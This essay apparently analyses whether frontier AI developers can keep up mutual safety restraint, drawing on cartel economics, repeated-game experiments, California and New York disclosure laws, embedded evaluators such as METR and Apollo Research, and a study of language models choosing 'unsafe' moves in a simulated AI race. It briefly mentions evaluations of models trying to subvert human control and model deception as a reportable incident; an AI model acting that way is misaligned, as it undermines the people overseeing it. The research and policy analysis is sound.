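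| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR needs no approval to publish, but Anthropic can redact some categories of information |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Narrow biosecurity reviews | Publication needs Anthropic's permission |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control | Two public reports, which OpenAI may redact, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
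| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

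In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz pointed out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a trigger strategy, this gap matters more than the number of evaluators. METR's work at Anthropic could show OpenAI that Anthropic had broken a promise. Anthropic has no comparable way to find out about OpenAI, so it would be slower to punish a breach by OpenAI.

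The evaluators at OpenAI also have less contact with employees than the pledge suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

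Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if Apollo learns something informally from an employee and can't establish it independently, it can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Rivals would then know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but might not know what.

### Who learns what the law requires firms to report?

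California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives the state more information about developers' precautions than it gives their rivals. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Those summaries cover the period before release, when rivals can see least, but the law doesn't make them public.

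From 2027, California will publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents. Rivals may learn that something went wrong but not at which firm, so they won't know which one to punish. The law also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control, for instance, counts only if it causes death or injury, though some forms of deception by a model count separately.

SB 53 makes faking precautions riskier. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and lets the attorney general seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own published framework. Rivals would learn from a lawsuit that the state suspected a breach, but probably long after it happened.

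New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. Lawfare notes that the California and New York laws tie their provisions to annual revenue of at least $500 million, so a small newcomer could escape them. Illinois' SB 315 is another transparency bill that Anthropic backed, according to The Decoder. Any audit under that bill would help a trigger strategy only if other developers learned the findings.

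In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Those that sign the voluntary code of practice also send the office safety reports on their models. They don't have to publish the full reports, and they have to publish summaries only where these would help to assess or reduce the risk.

Regulators who can punish a breach themselves can deter it without telling rivals. Amodei has called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models. A developer that expected such an agency to catch a breach would have a reason to be careful even if its competitors never learned of the breach.

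### Trade secrets and hidden projects

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its November study. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

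This objection is weaker for precautions than for pace, since proof that a company ran its tests needn't reveal how it trained the model. Even on pace, METR could publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence. But rivals would then have to trust METR's judgment, because they couldn't examine that evidence themselves.

Companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. One proposal Reuters describes would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would make it harder for one team to judge two rivals by the same standard. It would also require more evaluators, who are already scarce. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet its chief executive said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR,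 the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

Evaluators can be a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for accessing public models, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's hardware. They can also report that a monitoring system has weaknesses without explaining how to exploit them.

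Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also runs a joint business group with the company. A group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it depends on companies for access. A favourable report won't reassure a rival that suspects the evaluator of being lenient with the company it assesses.

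In principle, a company's silence could be informative. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a firm may reveal even mediocre results if it can prove them at no cost and everyone knows it has them. The firms with the best results disclose them, which makes the silent firms look worse on average. The best of the silent firms then disclose too, and this repeats until every firm except the worst has a reason to disclose.

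This reasoning fails when a firm has an innocent reason for silence, such as protecting a trade secret, or when nobody knows that it had results to disclose. Any company could have withdrawn from METR's spring exercise without public notice. Announcing the participants at the start would have made a withdrawal visible.

A company could also hide an entire project. In the spring exercise, the four companies confirmed to METR that they had shared their best models. An evaluator who can talk freely to staff has a better chance of hearing about a hidden project. Computing records would help too, because a large training run occupies many chips for weeks. An evaluator who compared a company's total computing use with its known projects would see an unexplained excess if there were a big secret run, but almost none if the company had skipped a week of safety tests.

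## How do the number of firms and the differences between them matter?

When there are only two developers, each has one rival to watch. In a larger industry, a hasty firm can take customers from several careful firms at once, and each careful firm gets a smaller share of the profits from restraint.

### Thresholds for more than two firms

Economists usually show the effect with prices. In the price-fixing example of Ivaldi and colleagues, a firm that undercuts its rivals takes the whole profit once and earns nothing afterwards. If n firms split a total profit of π equally, each holds its price if

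(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π,

which gives δ* = 1 − 1/n. The highest interest rate at which the firms can collude is 1/(n − 1) per period, so adding a third firm halves it from 100 to 50 percent.

To extend the careful/hasty game, assume that a lone hasty firm gains 5 from each of its n − 1 careful rivals, while mutual care still pays each firm 10 and mutual haste 6. Then

δ* = 5(n − 1)/(4 + 5(n − 1)).

The last column below gives the longest time rivals can take to respond to a deviation, assuming 10 percent interest and a 70 percent chance each year that the contest continues.

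| Firms | δ* for prices | δ* for precautions | Longest response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 15 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 9 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 5 months |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 3 months |

The response time includes any delay in detecting a deviation. If rivals need six months to act after noticing one, they have about three months to notice it when there are three firms. With five firms, they would respond too late even if they noticed it at once.

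These thresholds assume that a hasty firm gains as much from its seventh rival as from its first. If being early is worth 5 in total, however many rivals there are, δ* stays at 5/9. The true threshold is probably somewhere in between, because a developer needs computing power to serve the customers it wins. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a result by Olivier Compte and others for price-fixing firms with limited capacity. If five equal firms can together supply 10 percent more than customers want, a firm that undercuts the rest can raise its sales by only 10 percent, and δ* is 0.2 instead of 0.8.

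The threshold also rises more slowly if general haste is more damaging in a crowded industry. With five developers, cutting the payoff from mutual haste from 6 to 3 lowers δ* from 0.83 to 0.74. Something similar happens when firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. In the textbook version, with a straight-line demand curve,

δ* = (n + 1)²/[(n + 1)² + 4n],

which is 0.53 for two firms and only 0.64 for five.

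Extra firms might help if everyone could respond instantly. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, the firms can sustain joint pacing once the hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), the growth they give up by slowing. If n firms each lowered the others' profits at rate β, joint progress would raise profits at a rate of only α − (n − 1)β, so they would give up less by slowing. In the earlier worked case, two firms needed a hazard of 0.5, but three would accept pacing at any hazard because joint progress would no longer raise their profits. This case is extreme, since a third rival may do less damage than the second, but it shows that adding firms weakens restraint mainly through the extra profit a deviator earns before the others react.

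In Gan's model, the labs can't react, and catastrophe is more likely when there are more of them. With four or five labs, each puts 95 percent of its computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. They finish in under 15 months with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for three labs. Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may do less research as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

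The number of labs also affects whether rivals follow a lab that slows down alone. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the payoff each surviving lab gets whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times that payoff, and with four, more than eight times.

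### Blame and misunderstanding

More firms produce more false alarms. Suppose each careful developer has a 5 percent chance per period of appearing to break restraint, perhaps because of a mistaken leak about a skipped test. If any such alarm makes all the firms rush, the chance of losing restraint by mistake in each period is 10 percent with two firms, 23 percent with five, and 34 percent with eight.

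Punishing a deviation by having every firm rush also hurts firms that did nothing wrong. If one of five developers deviates, the other four each lose 4 per period to impose the same loss on the culprit. They could instead cut only the culprit off from shared research or computing power, but each would prefer to keep doing business with the culprit and let the others cut it off.

Firms may not agree on what counts as a breach. If each firm independently has a 90 percent chance of understanding a testing commitment as intended, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent for two firms and 43 percent for eight. Ivaldi and colleagues find it intuitive that large groups have more trouble coordinating, but say there is little economic research on the question. Some evidence suggests that disagreement can matter more than cheating. *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson 2006) cites a survey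 of cartels by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, who found that bargaining problems ended about a quarter of cartel episodes and undermined collusion much more often than secret cheating did.

### Two are few and four are many

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, tested the effect of the number of firms in the laboratory. Participants acted as firms in markets of two, three, four or five, and faced the same rivals in every round. Each chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Firms that colluded perfectly would together produce only as much as a monopolist. If each firm maximized its own profit in each round, total output would be higher, at the Nash equilibrium of the single-round game.

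Some pairs of firms colluded. Markets with three firms produced roughly the Nash output. Markets with four or five firms never colluded, and usually produced the Nash output or more. Output in some of them was close to the level at which firms make no profit.

Impatience is an unlikely explanation for such a sharp change. Under quantity competition, δ* rises only from 0.53 with two firms to 0.61 with four, and the formula doesn't strictly apply to an experiment with a limited number of rounds. Participants in the larger groups more likely struggled to work out what the others were trying to do.

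Later studies mostly agree that collusion is more common with fewer firms. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Fonseca and colleagues found in 2018 that participants who couldn't communicate colluded more as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. In 2014, Waichman and colleagues found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not significant among managers.

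Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran experimental markets for 1,200 periods. Pairs of firms gradually learned to collude, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and their average output stayed above the Nash level. AI developers won't get that much practice, since 1,200 rounds would take 600 years at two model generations a year. But they can talk to each other in public, and they know far more about their rivals than the participants did.

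### When some firms are less patient

Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, studied price-fixing when firms have different discount factors. A firm with discount factor δ holds its price only if it gets at least a share 1 − δ of the collusive profit, so impatient firms need larger shares. The required shares can't add up to more than the whole market, so n firms can collude only if their average discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, proved that when the average is lower, firms compete in every period of every equilibrium, even if they can vary their shares over time.

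Firms can meet the required average discount factor and still need a very unequal split of the market. For example, three firms with discount factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7, which is above the required 0.67, but the impatient firm would need 70 percent of the market. The patient firms might not agree to that.

Andersson reports that in Harrington's model, two firms with discount factors above 0.5 agree to split the market equally, even if one is much more patient. Andersson found this surprising and modelled the negotiation as alternating offers. The patient firm can then hold out for better terms, but the impatient firm still needs a large enough share to keep it from cheating. Either firm can end up with more than half the market.

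A more patient developer could pay a less patient one to stay careful. Suppose firm A has a discount factor of 0.9 and firm B has one of 0.5, too low for B to stay careful without payment. If A pays B 0.5 at the end of each period in which B was careful, B's total from staying careful rises from 20 to 21, the same as it would get by deviating. A's total falls from 100 to 95, still more than the 69 it would get by deviating. A could pay up to 3.1 per period before it would do better by deviating. A payment of that size would keep B careful at any discount factor above about 0.21.

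### Leaders, laggards and firms with other businesses

Payoffs can also differ between firms, so that each firm has its own critical discount factor, (T − R)/(T − P). Whether restraint holds then depends on the firm with the least reason to stay careful. In the examples below, each firm's AI profit rises by 5 if it is hasty while the others are careful.

| Firm | Hasty alone (T) | All careful (R) | All hasty (P) | δ* |
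| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader that would lose a lot in a race | 25 | 20 | 12 | 0.38 |
| Leader that would do well in a race | 25 | 20 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Laggard | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Firm with a separate profit of 50 | 65 | 60 | 56 | 0.56 |
| The same firm, if haste costs its other business 2 | 63 | 60 | 54 | 0.33 |

A leader earns more profit than a laggard, but this makes it a more reliable partner only if a race would take away much of that profit. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same problem in price-fixing. A firm with lower costs than its rival can still make money in a price war by charging just below the rival's cost. If its cost advantage is a quarter of its profit margin at the agreed price and the firms split the market equally, its δ* rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A developer that can train models more cheaply than its rivals might likewise have less to lose from a race.

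A firm that lags behind its rivals has little to lose by abandoning restraint, because it earns almost as little under restraint as in a race. It may also expect to go out of business. In the model in *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars* (1999), collusion is hard to sustain when one firm fails to keep up with its competitors or a low-quality firm enters the market. In both cases, one firm is likely to leave the market soon after deviating, so its rivals can't punish it for long.

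Developers can reduce this problem by agreeing on a ceiling for capability instead of a common speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, the firm behind races until it catches up, so it gives up nothing before then. A common speed limit would keep it behind. However, the lagging firm may accept the ceiling while far below it, then refuse to stop once it gets there.

Profits from other businesses, such as Google's and Meta's advertising, don't change δ* by themselves, because a firm keeps them whether or not it is careful. They make restraint easier to sustain if an AI accident would drive away advertisers or lead regulators to scrutinize the rest of the company. They can also make it harder, since a rich parent company can fund an AI division through years of losses that would force a smaller rival to stop.

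### Firms outside the arrangement

Some firms will probably never join. Suppose that such outsiders take a share s of two developers' profits for as long as both developers are careful, but that a hasty developer stays far enough ahead to lose nothing to them. Mutual care then pays 10(1 − s), and

δ* = (5 + 10s)/9.

At δ = 0.9, restraint holds as long as the outsiders take no more than 31 percent. If they take more than 40 percent, no amount of patience can sustain it, because mutual care yields a lower payoff than mutual haste. At the same discount factor, the limit falls to 26 percent for three developers, 16 percent for five and 1 percent for eight.

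Outsiders don't affect δ* if they take the same share of profits whatever the developers do, because all the payoffs then shrink by the same proportion. They make restraint harder to sustain when they gain specifically because the developers are careful, for example by releasing a new model while the developers are still testing theirs.

Short-lived entry does less damage to collusion. In one of Ivaldi and colleagues' examples, an entrant appears with probability μ in each period, wipes out two firms' collusive profit for that period and leaves. The threshold rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − μ), which is only 0.57 if μ is 25 percent.

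A growing group of outsiders can end restraint even while its share is below the limit. If two developers at δ = 0.9 both know that outsiders' share will pass 31 percent on a certain date and stay above it, they know restraint will fail then. That removes their reason for restraint in the period before, and so on back to the present, so restraint fails now. The developers could prevent this by dropping the precautions that lose them the most customers, if that would keep the outsiders' share below the limit.

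An outsider can catch up with leaders that slow down only if it does its own research. Suppose the leaders develop at half speed while such an outsider continues at full speed. If it starts six months of full-speed progress behind, it draws level after a year. It could eventually push the frontier past what safety knowledge can handle, and the careful firms would then be giving up profit without avoiding the disaster. A firm that can only copy the leaders has nothing new to copy until they move, so it can take their customers but doesn't advance the frontier.

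### How many developers would have to agree?

At least five American companies were developing models at or near the frontier in late 2026. Gan takes the figure of three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from a count. METR's spring exercise covered the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The fifth company is xAI, SpaceX's AI arm. On September 29, all five and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

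If rivals take six months to respond and the interest rate is 10 percent, three firms can sustain restraint only if the contest has at least a 56 percent chance of continuing each year. For five firms, the chance must be at least 77 percent. A developer that expects AI to transform the economy within a few years could easily put the chance below that.

Leaders at four of the five firms have publicly supported slower development. Fudenberg and Koh name Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, as supporters of Amodei's proposal. They name no one from Meta, but they list only examples. If Meta stayed out and took a fifth of the other four firms' profits while they were careful, those four would need a discount factor of at least 0.89 to sustain restraint. At 70 percent yearly survival, they would have to respond to a deviation within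 about three months.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are also outside the accord. If three of them could match the American firms, restraint would have to hold among eight developers. If they mostly copy American models, they matter more as competitors for customers. Amodei has remarked that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Grandhi reports that open-weight models are catching up, but neither claim establishes how much of the outsiders' progress would continue if the leaders slowed down.

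High costs should keep the number of leading developers small. Few newcomers could match what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power, and Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion is easier when entry is hard. But imitating a frontier model is much cheaper than developing one, so many firms can sell something almost as good a little later.

High costs limit how many developers can advance the frontier, and so how many must be careful to avoid a shared disaster. Imitators do not add to that number, but they reduce what frontier developers earn. This makes restraint harder to sustain if imitators take customers only from careful developers. They also copy hasty ones, however, which can make restraint easier. For example, if imitation lowers the payoff from being hasty alone from 15 to 12 and the payoff from mutual care from 10 to 9, δ* falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

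Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, and each bears the full hazard that its research adds, so all of them slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Actual open releases are very different from this. They often come late, companies keep some research private, and published findings also help foreign rivals.

Imitators look like a smaller obstacle to restraint than another well-funded developer with its own chips and research. Imitators can make both rushing and caution less profitable, while a developer that can advance the frontier alone can put all the others at risk by refusing to slow down.

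## Has restraint held in experiments and in other industries?

Nobody can measure an AI developer's discount factor, but an experimenter can set one by letting a computer end the game at random.

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) used this method with 266 New York University students. Each student played 23 to 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and the computer drew a new partner at random for each one. In every round, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 points, and the cooperator earned 12. If both defected, they earned 25 each. If both cooperated, they earned 32, 40 or 48 each, depending on the session. The chance of another round, δ, was either 1/2 or 3/4.

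The formula (T − R)/(T − P) gives the critical discount factor for each reward. The last two columns give the share of players who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all games.

| Reward for mutual cooperation | δ* | Cooperated at δ = 0.5 | Cooperated at δ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

Only the version with a reward of 32 and δ = 0.5 falls below its threshold. Cooperation there fell with practice from 29 percent in the earliest games to about 6 percent in late ones. Cooperation was also low just above the threshold, with only 26 percent of players cooperating when δ was 0.75 and the threshold was 0.72. Practice didn't reliably increase cooperation, which fell over the course of eight of the 15 sessions in which it could be an equilibrium.

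Other experiments show the same pattern. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a draft of a survey published in 2018, pooled data on 2,415 participants from 15 studies. In the seventh game they played, 14 percent of participants opened by cooperating when δ was below the threshold, and 49 percent when it was above. Patience made a large difference, but about half the participants still opened by defecting when cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

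### Why crossing the threshold is not enough

A player who isn't sure its rival will cooperate also has to consider how much it would lose by cooperating alone. The formula for δ* doesn't include that loss.

Suppose a developer thinks its rival will play either the grim strategy or permanent haste. The next table gives the lowest probability of the rival playing the grim strategy at which the developer should play it too, using the payoffs of 15, 10, 6 and 2.

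| δ | How sure a developer must be |
| --- | --- |
| 5/9 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 11% |

At δ = 0.6, restraint can be an equilibrium, but a developer should start it only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival will do the same. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant if it is worth trying against a rival who is equally likely to play either strategy. Here, risk dominance requires δ of at least 9/13, or about 0.69. With 10 percent interest and a 70 percent chance each year that the contest continues, this stricter requirement cuts the longest tolerable response time from 15 months to just under ten.

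Risk dominance predicts behaviour better than the basic threshold does. In the survey data, 56 percent of players opened their seventh game by cooperating when cooperation was risk dominant, and 16 percent when it wasn't. By the fifteenth game the figures were 63 and 20 percent.

Meeting even this stricter test doesn't guarantee cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey includes two versions of the game with δ = 0.875 in which cooperation was risk dominant and the basic threshold was low, at 0.25 and 0.33. In the first, a lone cooperator lost a third of what mutual cooperation was worth, and 86 percent of players opened the seventh game by cooperating. In the second, a lone cooperator lost three and a half times what mutual cooperation was worth, and only about a third of players did so.

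The payoff of 2 to a lone careful firm therefore matters more for the developers than it did in the grim-strategy calculation. If a lone careful firm lost 10 instead of earning 2, the minimum probability each firm would need to assign to its rival also being careful before starting would rise from 11 to 34 percent at δ = 0.9.

Experience also matters. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the pooled data to predict the share of players who would open with cooperation in one particular prisoner's dilemma:

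| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners barely responded to how long the game was likely to last. They learned to respond to it by playing the whole game many times. AI developers can't learn this way because they have only one contest, but they can hire people to work out the incentives.

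Students' experience in earlier games affected how they played later ones. In the version with a reward of 40 and δ = 0.75, students were about 34 percentage points more likely to open a game with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. A group that starts with little cooperation can therefore stay uncooperative even when its incentives favour cooperation.

Experiments also support the argument about a known last period, though not perfectly. In a 2005 experiment, Pedro Dal Bó found more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length. Lugovskyy and colleagues had groups pay into a shared fund and didn't find this difference in overall contributions, but contributions fell more sharply towards the end when everyone knew which round was last.

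### Mistakes and forgiveness

Theoretical models often use permanent punishment, but players in laboratory experiments rarely do. Dal Bó and Fréchette could account for about 80 percent of the data from experienced players in the 2011 experiment with two strategies, always defecting and tit-for-tat. They found little sign of the grim strategy, which responds to a defection by defecting forever.

In that experiment, players could see exactly what their partner had chosen. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber added random errors in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). In their main sessions, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8, and players saw their partner's resulting action but not the intended one. The chance of another round was 7/8, and the benefit that a cooperator gave their partner ranged from 1.5 to 4 times the cost of cooperating.

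The grim strategy works badly when errors are this common. Two players who both mean to cooperate get through a round without an error 77 percent of the time, so the first error comes after about four rounds on average, while the game lasts eight. Tit-for-tat recovers from an error only when another error cancels it.

Players still cooperated much more in the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium. The successful strategies there were lenient, meaning that players didn't retaliate for the first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning that players tried to return to cooperation after a punishment. Accidents alone trigger retaliation one time in 64 from a player who waits for two defections in a row, compared with one time in eight from a player who retaliates at once.

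A partner who recognizes this leniency can defect every other round without ever being punished. Leniency is still worthwhile when mistakes are common and few partners exploit it. That may be true of small lapses among AI developers, such as a late report or a test that two firms interpret differently. Developers have less reason to overlook a rival's secret training run, because nobody starts one by accident and it could give the rival a lasting lead.

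Dal Bó and Fréchette also cite an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette in which players saw only a noisy public signal of each other's actions. Players cooperated more when the signal was less noisy.

### AI races played by people

The experiments so far have used abstract payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people recruited online completed a game in pairs, playing as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose to develop safely and move one step forward, or unsafely and move one and a half. The race ended at random after at least five rounds, and the player ahead won 100 units. But a winner who had been unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

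In this game, unlike a standard prisoner's dilemma, the players earn more when both rush than when both play safe, unless the accumulated risk outweighs the gain. This makes retaliation a weak threat. A player who abandons mutual safety earns 2.4 in that round, and if the rival retaliates from then on, it still earns 2 per round, twice what it earned under mutual safety. It also stays half a step ahead and wins the prize unless the setback occurs.

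The table compares the expected payoffs with what participants did. The equilibrium column covers four simple strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Equilibrium play | Unsafe choices after round one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | Unsafe | 64% |
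| 60% | 59 | 27 | Unsafe | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | Safe, while the rival is safe | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 60 percent, two safe players do more than twice as well as two unsafe ones, but mutual safety still isn't an equilibrium. At 90 percent, it can be. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but participants hardly responded to the change, and the data didn't support the prediction.

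People acted somewhat less safely when the risk was 10 percent, but the researchers added that version later and recruited a different mix of participants. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants at the 10 percent risk level and 23 percent at the 60 percent level. In regressions that controlled for such differences, the risk level had no statistically significant effect.

The rival's conduct predicted participants' choices better. In a regression without interaction terms, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. This resembles a trigger strategy, but participants may have been trying to keep up with the rival rather than punish it. An unsafe choice would serve either motive, so the experiment can't separate them.

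The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker. It comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned and depends on the statistical model. In the model that included each player's first move, players who were further ahead were less likely to be unsafe if both players had just been safe. The effect was no longer significant when the model left out the first move. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

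The experiment also provides little evidence about a disaster that would ruin every firm. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so a player could avoid all risk by finishing second, whereas a developer that shares the danger with its rivals would still be exposed if it lost the race.

### AI races played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race. Each model played against copies of itself, producing 60 player records per model. The table shows how often each model was unsafe in the first five rounds.

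| Player | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Models with similar averages could play very differently. Claude Opus 5 played unsafely in almost every low-risk round and almost no high-risk rounds, so it came closest to the sharp change that game theory predicts. GPT-5-nano played mostly safely at every risk level. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. Humans showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three.

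The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, it accounted for only 4 percent of the predictive weight, so a threat to retaliate wouldn't do much to deter a player like that.

Two of the models also played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's restraint declined steadily as the group grew, although the price-fixing formulas and human market experiments suggest it would. But adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and each percentage is an average of only 30 races.

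The models' choices may also reflect their instructions more than strategic reasoning. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than avoided it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, not one of the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. The seven models may have understood more, but a sensible-looking sequence of moves doesn't show that a model weighed the future.

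### How long do cartels last?

Firms have far more at stake than students, and some have kept up costly cooperation for years without an enforceable contract. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Levenstein and Suslow reviewed studies of price-fixing agreements from many industries. The cartels lasted about five years on average, but few lasted close to that long. Many fell apart within a year, while others lasted a decade or more.

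New entrants and disputes over how to adjust to changed conditions ended more cartels than cheating did. The cartels that lasted usually had an organization that could renegotiate shares and check what members were selling. This suggests that a fixed list of precautions for AI developers could become obsolete before anyone cheated on it. AI models change faster than most of the products that cartels have sold, so developers would have to renegotiate more often.

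Levenstein and Suslow examined the causes more closely in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), a statistical study of about 80 international cartels that competition authorities had caught. The cartels lasted around eight years on average. Market interest rates had no significant effect on their survival, but signs that a member had become less patient, such as financial trouble, did. This fits the arithmetic of δ, in which ordinary interest rates matter little and a firm's fear for its survival matters a lot.

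Their results on punishment fit the simple theory less well. Cartels that compensated members who had sold less than their share were less likely to break up, but cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse by themselves. Retaliation may have caused some of these collapses by starting fights that the members couldn't stop, or troubled cartels may have had more cheats to punish. A threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out, so actual retaliation will mostly be observed where deterrence has failed.

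Samples of convicted cartels are also biased toward durable ones. Suppose half of all cartels are fragile and break up at a rate of 100 percent a year, while half are durable and break up at 5 percent a year. If the authorities catch cartels at a rate of 15 percent a year, they will catch 13 percent of the fragile ones and 75 percent of the durable ones. The average cartel will last 2.9 years, but the average convicted cartel will have lasted 4.4 years. Fragile cartels will make up only 15 percent of convictions.

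Cartel records can also understate how long cartels last. Without the authorities, the durable cartels in this example would have lasted 20 years instead of five. Stigler objected to such records because cartels that hide well may never appear in them.

One way around the problem is to study legal cartels, which had no need to hide. Finland allowed cartels for decades after the Second World War and kept a register of them. In *Cartels Uncovered* (2018), Ari Hyytinen, Frode Steen and Otto Toivanen used the register and estimated that cartels there tended to persist once they had formed. Members of a legal cartel can meet openly and keep records, so they can monitor each other more easily than members of a secret one can.

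Cartels are good evidence that rivals can cooperate for years, but weaker evidence about safety restraint. A price-fixing firm sees the benefit in its accounts each quarter, whereas a developer that takes a precaution may never find out whether it prevented anything.

### Nuclear operators and their shared risk

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident hurt every American nuclear operator, because the federal regulator stopped issuing operating licences for months and public support for nuclear power fell. Before the end of the year, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

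The political scientist Joseph Rees told INPO's story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at the worst plant could shut down even the best. INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team typically spends about two weeks watching people work, then grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but presents them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

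Safety improved while INPO was growing. In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had one or two. INPO can't be credited with all of this improvement, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident.

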